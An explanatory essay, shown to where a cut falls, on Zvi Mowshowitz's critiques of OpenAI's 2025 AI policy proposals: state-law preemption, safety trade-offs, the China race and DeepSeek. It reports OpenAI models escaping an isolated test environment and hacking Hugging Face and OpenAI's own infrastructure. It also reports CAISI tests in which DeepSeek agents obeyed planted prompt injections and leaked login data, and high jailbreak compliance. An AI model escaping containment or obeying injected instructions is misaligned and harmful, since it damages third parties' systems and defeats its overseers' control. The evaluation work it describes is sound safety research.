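# Zvi Mowshowitz's critiques of OpenAI's Economic Blueprint and its submission to the US AI Action Plan

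## What did OpenAI propose in early 2025, and who criticised it?

OpenAI made two sets of proposals for American AI policy in early 2025. It released its Economic Blueprint on 13 January, and on 13 March it sent the White House advice on the AI Action Plan that the new Trump administration was drafting. In both documents, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state AI laws, keep training data open to them, and help pay for power lines and data centres. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised both at length. He objected that OpenAI framed AI as a race with China, sought relief from safety rules without accepting binding ones in return, said little about the technology's dangers, and wrote in a tone he found deeply cynical. He still accepted many of the individual requests. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the first of his three posts on the subject, he wrote that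 he agreed with a majority of those in the Blueprint.

### The critic and the signatory

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which now consists largely of AI roundups. The hundredth, *AI #100* (2025), covered the week in which Trump returned to office. In *Bet on it*, a podcast interview, McKenzie suggested calling Mowshowitz a "public intellectual", and Mowshowitz offered "rogue journalist about AI" as another label. McKenzie had first heard of him as a big name in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Mowshowitz usually restates and answers a document point by point, so his posts on OpenAI contain dozens of small judgements as well as a few large ones.

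He also starts from a premise that many readers of policy papers do not share. In the last of the three posts, *More on Various AI Action Plans*, Mowshowitz (2025) states flatly that "AI poses existential risks", meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of his complaints depend heavily on that premise, especially the one about what OpenAI left out, but others, such as his dislike of subsidies, do not depend on it.

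Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the Blueprint's foreword and sent the March submission. An article excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM* describes him as a former Democratic consultant who became a fixer in technology regulation. Mowshowitz identifies him as the person in charge of the March document. Neither document credits anyone else, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wording reflects Lehane's views and how much it reflects those of OpenAI's researchers.

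### The California bill behind the dispute

Part of the quarrel goes back to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and which OpenAI and others opposed. Its sponsors wanted to stop people from using such models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to file safety plans with California's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon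 Valley* (2024). The newspaper added that they would have faced liability if those models did harm or posed an imminent threat to the public.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

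A veto on those terms left room for another bill. It also gave companies a reason to seek federal legislation because, as Brice pointed out, SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law. They wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. OpenAI wanted it above all for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The bill's drafters had tried to identify these models by cost and computing power. The Blueprint defines them more loosely, as state-of-the-art large language models "that lead on capability benchmarks".

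### The Blueprint

OpenAI (2025) announced the Blueprint in the final week of Joe Biden's presidency (Nover, 2025), calling for common-sense rules that would apply nationwide. The full text, *AI in America*, runs to 15 pages. Lehane's foreword compares AI to the early motor car, which Britain held back with regulation and America helped along with roads. A page of general positions follows, then three parts, each with a list of "solutions".

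"Competitiveness and Security" deals with frontier models and national security. OpenAI asks the federal government to share threat intelligence with AI companies, give them access to classified computing clusters for testing their models, and help them export to allied countries while limiting exports to adversaries. It also proposes a voluntary pathway for companies to work with the government to evaluate models and in return receive preemption from state rules on the same risks. Mowshowitz called this "a fully optional safe harbor". A safe harbor shields a company from legal duties or liability if it meets stated conditions, which here would be taking part in the pathway.

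In "Rules of the Road", OpenAI turns from the government to AI developers and users. It says developers should prevent their models from producing child sexual abuse material and attach provenance data, a record of origin, to AI-generated images, video and sound. In its view, users should be able to personalise their tools and control their data, and should be responsible for how they use the tools. OpenAI also presents the states more favourably than in the first part, describing them as laboratories for democracy that can try out AI in schools and healthcare.

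The last part, "Infrastructure as Destiny", has the most proposals. They include economic zones with faster permits, a compact among allied countries to ease access to capital and supply chains, more federal spending on transmission lines, and government purchase commitments to draw in private investors. OpenAI also wants an assurance that AI models may learn from publicly available information. One proposal would instead put a duty on the industry by requiring AI companies to provide computing power to public universities.

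Mowshowitz published his first post the same week. He saw two documents in one, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Star-Spangled AI*, the group described the Blueprint as "one part policy and two parts politics", but found a number of strong ideas among the rhetoric.

### From R1 to the request for comments

On 20 January Trump took office and revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters. (OpenAI and Mowshowitz mostly write "open source" or "open" for this.) Within the week, R1 was Mowshowitz's first choice for a large share of his queries.

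Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his staff to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February the government asked the public for advice in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which set a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages. Its stated purpose was to find the policies needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. That wording invited answers about competition, but the list of suggested topics was much wider and included risks, regulation, and technical and safety standards.

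OpenAI reissued the Blueprint, *AI in America*, on 20 February 2025 with added proposals on education and training for work with AI. The March submission links to this updated version.

### The March submission

OpenAI's letter (Lehane, 2025) takes up the full 15 pages. The first five cover the prospects of AI and the contest with China, and the proposals follow under five numbered headings.

The first proposal is preemption of state laws on frontier model security. Lehane suggests that the Commerce Department run a single "front door" through which AI companies would deal with the federal government, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance on AI's national security risks. Companies that chose to join would get help against security threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from those state laws. He cites 781 AI-related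 bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He concedes in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could endorse the idea in its plan but could not put it into effect alone.

On export controls, Lehane would keep the three tiers of the diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries by their access to advanced AI chips, but change which countries belong in each. The top tier would expand to include countries that commit to "democratic AI" principles and pose little risk of passing chips on. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting chips or other American technology leak to bottom-tier countries, and they would get help to move up. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would stay in the bottom tier, cut off from the chips. He also wants to abolish the caps on how much computing power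 a country may buy, and to coordinate worldwide bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips.

Lehane argues that training a model on copyrighted works falls under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission. He asks the government to weigh in on lawsuits where that principle is at stake, and to oppose foreign copyright rules that would bind American firms.

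The submission's fourth topic is infrastructure, and much of this material repeats the Blueprint. The additions include support for a sovereign wealth fund, a National Transmission Highway Act on the scale of the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, and the use of emergency production powers to give data centres priority for transformers and turbines.

The fifth part is about the government as a customer. Lehane says federal security approval for a cloud-based AI product takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, and he proposes a faster route. He also wants the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data and to speed up the security clearances AI companies need for such work.

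### What changed between January and March

In its summary, OpenAI (2025) said that its March proposals came from the Blueprint, except for the copyright proposal, which updated it. In January, the company had asked that AI be able to learn from public information "just like humans do". This request was a single item on the infrastructure list and did not mention fair use. In March, OpenAI gave the request its own heading, invoked fair use and warned about DeepSeek.

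Although the March submission is described as "derived" from the January blueprint, it goes much further in places. The January text on exports is a few sentences about sharing with allies and withholding from adversaries, whereas the March tier scheme fills about three pages. On state law, OpenAI complained in January of a "patchwork" without naming any statute or bill. In March, Lehane named SB 1047 as an example of what companies should be free from, although Newsom had vetoed it almost six months earlier.

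The March submission omits the Blueprint's material in "Rules of the Road" on child safety and on labelling AI-generated content, along with its praise of the states as laboratories. The page limit may account for some of these omissions. Still, the submission contains fewer commitments for AI developers and more requests than the Blueprint did.

### The reaction in March

Mowshowitz had already reviewed the submission from Anthropic, a rival AI developer, which he thought said too little about existential risk but was thoughtful in its details. In *OpenAI #11*, he accepted several of the infrastructure ideas in OpenAI's letter and attacked most of the rest. The following week, in *More on Various AI Action Plans*, he turned to Google and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and answered people who had defended OpenAI.

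OpenAI was not alone in much of what it asked for. The White House received more than 8,000 comments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50*. Google also requested preemption of state laws on frontier models, and it wanted the law to treat training on copyrighted data as fair use. Anthropic did not mention copyright. It argued that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and concluded that the companies did not all want the same things.

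Critics from outside the AI safety world included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and other well-known artists, who signed a letter against the copyright requests of OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz reported this in his third post. Others noticed the shift in vocabulary. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that the word "safety" appeared just once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that OpenAI had avoided the term entirely. Lehane's letter for OpenAI in fact uses the word three times, once in the name of the US AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage where he wants the government to steer standards bodies and foreign regulators towards "pro-growth" policies. None of the three refers to a safety duty that OpenAI itself would have to meet.

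## What did he object to on state laws and safety?

Mowshowitz's most serious policy objection was to OpenAI's idea of exempting companies from state safety rules in return for cooperating with the federal government on testing their models. OpenAI described this trade in January and again in March, when the terms were more generous to companies.

OpenAI's January Blueprint addressed preemption of state laws in one item. A company that joined a voluntary pathway would help define evaluations, test its models and exchange information with federal experts "to support the companies' safeguards". Preemption would cover only the types of risk that the national security agencies involved would handle.

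By March the reward for participating was larger. Lehane wrote that participation would be "purely voluntary and optional" and that participants would get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. The word "including" implies further protections, but he does not list any. He also presents the scheme as relief from the 781 state bills, which is odd because those bills covered all kinds of AI and his preemption clause applies only to the ones about frontier model security. Some readers took the larger claim at face value. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) said that federal preemption could eliminate all the pending bills instantly.

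### What a company would gain and owe

Suppose a state requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a plan for keeping the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and fines developers that don't. The developer joins the federal pathway. It agrees with government scientists on some tests of the model's biological knowledge, runs them, perhaps on a classified computing cluster, and shares the results. Because biological weapons are a matter for national security agencies, the state can no longer demand the plan or impose the fine. The developer also gets threat briefings and expert help. Under the March terms, it gets an easier route to government contracts, protection for the confidential information it shares, and some relief from liability.

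The proposal is much less clear about developers' obligations. OpenAI proposed no minimum set of tests or pass mark. Developers would not have to delay releasing a model that did badly, or to publish its test results. OpenAI also did not say what happens to a company that joins, gains protection and then stops cooperating, or whether a person harmed by the model could still sue under ordinary state law. In both documents, OpenAI endorses the principle that developers should follow common-sense standards and be held accountable when they don't, but it names no penalty or enforcer.

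Federal agencies might well learn more from such tests than the state would have learned from a published plan. The public would learn less.

### "Less than zero"

Mowshowitz called this a request for "actively less than zero Federal regulations on safety". The argument is that if Congress does nothing, there are no federal safety duties, but states can impose their own. OpenAI's trade would add no federal duties and would stop states from imposing theirs on any company that signed up. The company could still ignore the federal arrangement whenever it became inconvenient.

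Mowshowitz saw "clear desirability of a common standard" over separate rules in each state, and he warmly approved of the government sharing what it knows about cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. He objected to making a voluntary safe harbor, granted in exchange for vague promises of cooperation, the country's entire safety plan. He also noted that the tests were meant to support the company's own safeguards, and that nobody in the scheme was responsible for deciding whether a model was fit to release.

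The argument's strength depends on what the states would otherwise have done. In January 2025 there was little state regulation to lose, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and no comparable law was in force. But by the end of the year California had SB 53 and New York had the RAISE Act, which both require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The loss Mowshowitz predicted was hypothetical when he wrote, but if Congress had accepted OpenAI's offer that spring, companies in the pathway would probably have escaped much of both laws.

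OpenAI had a reasonable case for a national standard. A company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state can set the terms for people who never voted for its legislators. Conflicting definitions and deadlines raise costs without improving safety, and small firms are the least able to pay for lawyers in every state. States also lack classified intelligence about weapons programmes, and OpenAI argued in the Blueprint that only the federal government could bring together experts with that kind of access. None of this is a reason to make the standard optional, which was the part Mowshowitz attacked.

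The fear of a patchwork of state laws has also held up poorly on frontier safety. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, had common requirements and showed "a meaningful consensus".

### Where his wording outruns the texts

In his March post, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was seeking "exemption from all liability". Lehane had asked for less than that. He wanted unspecified liability protections for companies that took part, and the only one he described was preemption of state rules on frontier model security, though the request arguably had no clear upper limit. Mowshowitz also claimed that OpenAI wanted no requirements on AI "whatsoever on any level", but both documents propose requiring AI companies to give computing power to public universities, and Lehane suggested security requirements for data centres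 abroad. The claim is much more accurate if limited to the safety of frontier models.

Lehane listed a guarantee against harmful state legislation among the powers of a scheme run by the Commerce Department. Mowshowitz thought this request made no legal sense and called it "a completely incoherent proposal", but he passed over the footnote in which Lehane concedes the need for an act of Congress. Congress could make such protection conditional on joining a federal programme. "Unfinished" would have been a fairer word than "incoherent", because the fault was in the drafting, which left the need for legislation to a footnote and did not outline what the statute would contain.

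Third, Mowshowitz complained on reaching page 7 of the Blueprint that OpenAI had not yet mentioned "even the possibility of any downside risks at all". That is wrong as stated. OpenAI mentions minimising AI's harms on page 2, and on page 7 it discusses misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states, as well as testing whether a model can create new cyber threats. It addresses CBRN risks on page 8, among the proposals he had not yet reached.

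### The risk that neither document discusses

Even so, he was right that neither document discusses loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Every danger that OpenAI described in early 2025 came from people: criminals, terrorists, spies, rival governments, and careless users. Mowshowitz considers loss of control the central risk of AI, so in his view a safety policy that omits it leaves out the most important topic.

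The gap is more striking in the March submission, where Lehane tells the White House that American companies are approaching artificial general intelligence, that the time needed to improve a model keeps shrinking, and that OpenAI sees no reason for the advances to stop soon. He then moves on to competition with China without discussing how to keep such systems under control. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported a similar shift among the top AI companies, from begging for regulation and warning of dangers to projecting confidence about growth.

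The omission also matters for the trade. Lehane cited SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, as an example of a law that participants should be exempt from. His examples of federal work were cyberattacks, CBRN threats and espionage. These were only examples, and a federal agency could have added loss of control later. But as written, the scheme would have removed the state duty that came closest to addressing that risk without replacing it.

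### Did OpenAI want no enforced constraints?

Mowshowitz ended his January post by writing, "OpenAI wants no enforced constraints on their behavior, and they want our money." The first half can be read as a prediction, which readers can now check against nearly two years of the company's conduct.

OpenAI did not get the trade it wanted from the federal government in 2025. House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws without imposing any obligations on companies in return, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike it from the budget bill. Three weeks later, the White House published the Action Plan. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also said Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. The plan put financial pressure on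 states but did not preempt their laws.

OpenAI next made a similar proposal in California. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom about SB 53, proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. As in the trade OpenAI proposed in January, a voluntary agreement elsewhere would replace a state duty. Newsom signed the bill in September.

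The same month as the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million behind it. It later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. That distinction is fair, but it would not much reassure a state legislator considering a similar bill.

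OpenAI had also sent subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, revealed in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home, and that it included a request for communications about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company wanted to know who was funding the group, and that subpoenas are routine in litigation. His reply explains the questions about Musk better than the request about SB 53. Mowshowitz wrote about all three episodes that autumn and accused OpenAI of lobbying in bad faith and of using the lawsuit against the bill's supporters.

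At the end of 2025, then, his verdict looked sound. OpenAI's stated positions changed a good deal in 2026.

### From voluntary to mandatory

OpenAI's position began to change before any crisis forced it to. In an industrial policy paper in April 2026, the company named loss of control as a risk. In May, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported that the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing and that Lehane had turned to a backup plan of persuading Democratic states to pass laws that could serve as a national model. Under this approach, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states adopt similar rules first and Congress then copies them. By that account, OpenAI's new support for state laws was at least partly tactical.

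Khan (2026) pointed out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the federal version came on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in a week when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meeting congressional leaders. The June paper reverses several of the Blueprint's terms that Mowshowitz had attacked. OpenAI now wanted the law to require frontier developers to assess their models for loss of control and misalignment, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and pay for an independent audit every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Companies that broke the rules would face enforceable consequences, and liability law "should not provide blanket safe harbors". OpenAI still proposed preemption, but states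 would now lose their power over frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework existed, not as a reward to companies for volunteering. OpenAI (2026) repeated that condition in its policy agenda the next day.

CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Mowshowitz responded quickly and mostly warmly in June. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he called the paper "highly reasonable" and wrote that, with good details, it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about extinction. He was willing to consider preemption once binding duties came with it, which suggests that his earlier objection was not absolute.

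He doubted that the duties would bind. He argued that million-dollar fines would mean nothing to companies of this size, and that billion-dollar fines probably would not be enough on their own. An administration could also decline to enforce the law, or enforce it only against companies it disliked. The state laws were already weak compromises, and Congress might weaken them further. He could accept a ban on state rules that duplicated the federal ones on audits or transparency. But if Congress barred states from regulating frontier risk at all and then never legislated again, he thought the country would have given up a lot for some modest disclosure. He also feared that politicians would treat the problem as solved. His approval depended on OpenAI's conduct, including that of "the PACs it supports".

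He was less worried that CAISI could not block a release. If an evaluation's results were bad enough, he expected the executive branch to intervene, with or without statutory authority, and the companies to cooperate.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's new law, SB 53, had no disclosure rule that covered the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53, called it a mistake to have left such a case out of SB 53.

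On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to Constantin, no other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law. The request was fairly narrow, however, because it defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers what happened to Hugging Face, but not the models' compromise of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

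Lehane (2026) went further on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and that the country needed mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. Until Congress acted, he thought states should keep raising standards, and he endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements came late and OpenAI gave up little by making them.

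Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a reversal. It was one compared with March 2025, when Lehane asked for a "purely voluntary" scheme, because he now wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. But most of the reversal had happened by June, before the break-in. Lehane also simplifies the past by listing SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", whereas Constantin describes it as a law the company once opposed. Neither description exactly fits the 2025 letter, in which Lehane asked for a way around the bill's requirements, not a veto.

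Mowshowitz's January verdict therefore no longer describes what OpenAI asks for. The company has publicly requested audits, incident reports and penalties that would apply to itself. It is less certain whether it will accept versions strict enough to hurt it. In September Lehane mentioned neither the size of any penalty nor the scope of preemption, the two points on which Mowshowitz had pressed hardest in June. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

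### Preemption at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed the act that Lehane's footnote called for. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, setting up a task force to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

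The most ambitious attempt in Congress has been the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These terms are stricter than those OpenAI proposed in early 2025, because the companies could not opt out of the audits. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the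 patchwork of state laws to remain, but thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

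## Was he right about the race with China?

OpenAI justified most of the requests in its two documents, including preemption, by pointing to China. Mowshowitz was right that this argument proved much less than OpenAI claimed, especially on copyright. But he dismissed the security risks of Chinese models too quickly, and he overstated what OpenAI wanted to ban.

In the Blueprint, OpenAI calls AI "a race America can and must win" and warns that investors' money may go to China instead. In March, Lehane added that China benefits from American state laws and from limits on the use of copyrighted work, and that DeepSeek's R1 showed that the American lead was narrowing. The commentator John Pressman pointed out in OpenAI's defence that the White House had asked how America could stay ahead. Some talk of China was therefore natural, but that doesn't make China a good reason for each of OpenAI's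 requests.

### Would $175 billion go to China?

OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and said the money would flow to Chinese-backed ones if the United States did not attract it. Mowshowitz read this as a threat. As a forecast, it is weak. On the page where OpenAI explains the claim, the only link is to its own earlier infrastructure paper. OpenAI doesn't say who held the money, or why investors who passed over America would choose China over Europe or the Gulf, or invest in AI at all.

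Eight days after the Blueprint came out, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture that included OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Lehane stressed in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that the money was private, not taxpayers'. This one American project therefore planned to spend almost three times what OpenAI had just said was available worldwide. Although this was only a plan, investors were clearly not about to abandon America for lack of federal help. By March Lehane had replaced the Blueprint's figure with "hundreds of billions" but kept the warning.

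### Do American rules help China?

Lehane argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law gives China an edge. Mowshowitz replied that every industry would like to say this about every rule. But he granted that China can escape some restrictions that bind American companies, and that the advantage "could be critical if we do EU-style things". They therefore disagree about how much particular rules hold back American companies, and Lehane did not estimate this for any rule.

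There has been little evidence since then that light rules have made America lose its lead. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In April, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's best model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months, but CAISI included benchmarks that DeepSeek had not chosen and some that were not public. CAISI also found that the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months, so it does not appear to be narrowing. A few months under one modest law can't settle the question, and a much heavier law might have had a different effect.

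Lehane's warning looks more justified for hacking skills, where the evidence changed quickly in 2026. In July, the British and American AI institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Two months later, an American developer reported that the newest model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks without human help. The developer rated its ability on a par with that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited that report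 in November and concluded that America could no longer count on a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

Chinese companies may have caught up partly by using American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) accuses DeepSeek and five other companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. It says DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, the model Lehane held up as a gauge of the race. OpenAI had made a similar accusation in a memo to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026). Neither preemption nor a win on fair use would close off Chinese companies' access to American models.

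### Is DeepSeek dangerous to its users?

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data. Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI seemed to misunderstand open models. DeepSeek can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded or take the data of people who run their own copy.

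That is correct, but it covers only one of the ways in which people depend on DeepSeek.

Lehane's warning about data applies fully to people who use DeepSeek's app or website, because every question they ask goes to the company's servers. Mowshowitz's reply was not about these users. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the service at any time, and its security has been poor. VentureBeat lists flaws in the iPhone app and a database that researchers found exposed in January 2025.

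He had in mind a downloaded copy, which is a fixed file on the user's own machine and sends nothing to DeepSeek unless the user connects it to software that does. It can still leak data to a criminal who knows how to trick the model, however. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025, running the downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It used them as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents built on American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent out users' login details in the simulation.

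Not all Chinese models share that weakness. In 2026, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appeared to resist such attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, according to NIST.

Chinese officials could still press DeepSeek to alter its next model, and a company that upgraded would install the change itself. It could test the new version first or keep the old one, but old models soon fall behind. Companies may also end up depending on a supplier whose terms are getting worse. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

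A model can also acquire flaws during training, before anyone downloads it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code and counted the vulnerabilities. With no political content in the request, 19 per cent of the answers were vulnerable, close to the 16 per cent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent. This effect is already in the weights, so nobody has to tamper with a downloaded copy to produce it. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone put it there on purpose. Training the model to follow the party line might have caused it by accident, but the code would be just as unsafe.

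In his sentence about manipulation, Lehane warned against "building on top of DeepSeek models in critical infrastructure", and later releases and trained-in flaws are both good reasons for that caution. Mowshowitz was therefore too harsh in treating the warning as a basic misunderstanding. His criticism is fairer on data, because Lehane wrote as if a free model carried the same risk as DeepSeek's own service.

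Lehane also said that DeepSeek's models give instructions for crimes more readily, and CAISI's results support him. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Some of that gap may come from filters that American companies run around the models they host. Lehane's explanation, that the models' behaviour reflects the Communist Party's contempt for American intellectual property, is speculation, since weak safety training would produce the same result.

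"State-controlled" is also poorly supported. Private investors own DeepSeek, and Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* found no indication that the party owns or controls it, although the government guards it closely as a security asset. The American agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns. The evidence for subsidies is better, since the House committee describes state investment funds and subsidised computing power behind leading Chinese developers.

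### Did OpenAI try to ban DeepSeek?

Mowshowitz titled one section of his March post "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek". The Internet Governance Project (2025) read the submission the same way and likened it to the earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok.

Lehane used the word "ban" or "banning" about Chinese technology in two places. In the first, he suggested that the United States "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips", which is about hardware and doesn't name DeepSeek. In the second, a list of possible security requirements for data centres in trusted countries, he proposed banning Chinese-made equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". He did not say who would decide which models do that, but the ban would very likely have covered DeepSeek, because five pages earlier he had said that its users give up their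 privacy and security.

Lehane's proposal would probably have kept DeepSeek's models out of a great many foreign data centres, but he did not propose to stop Americans from using the app or running the model at home. Mowshowitz's heading overstates the proposal by suggesting a general ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* described a narrower ban covering governments, militaries and intelligence services, but Lehane did not propose that either.

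Mowshowitz objects to the policy whatever its exact scope. He compared the policy to the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels and which he blames for weakening the industry it protects. When the head of Saudi Aramco praised DeepSeek that week, Mowshowitz thought American companies should respond by offering him something better, including open models.

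This advice has held up well. By November 2026, American companies as large as Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese open-weight models, and the House committee found that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance they wanted. The committee's first recommendation is to build one. It also wants to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a concern close to the one Lehane had raised. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) likewise rejects both a ban and doing nothing. Restrictions for high-risk uses are compatible with Mowshowitz's argument about competition, though he did not allow for them in March 2025.

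### Who would have got the chips?

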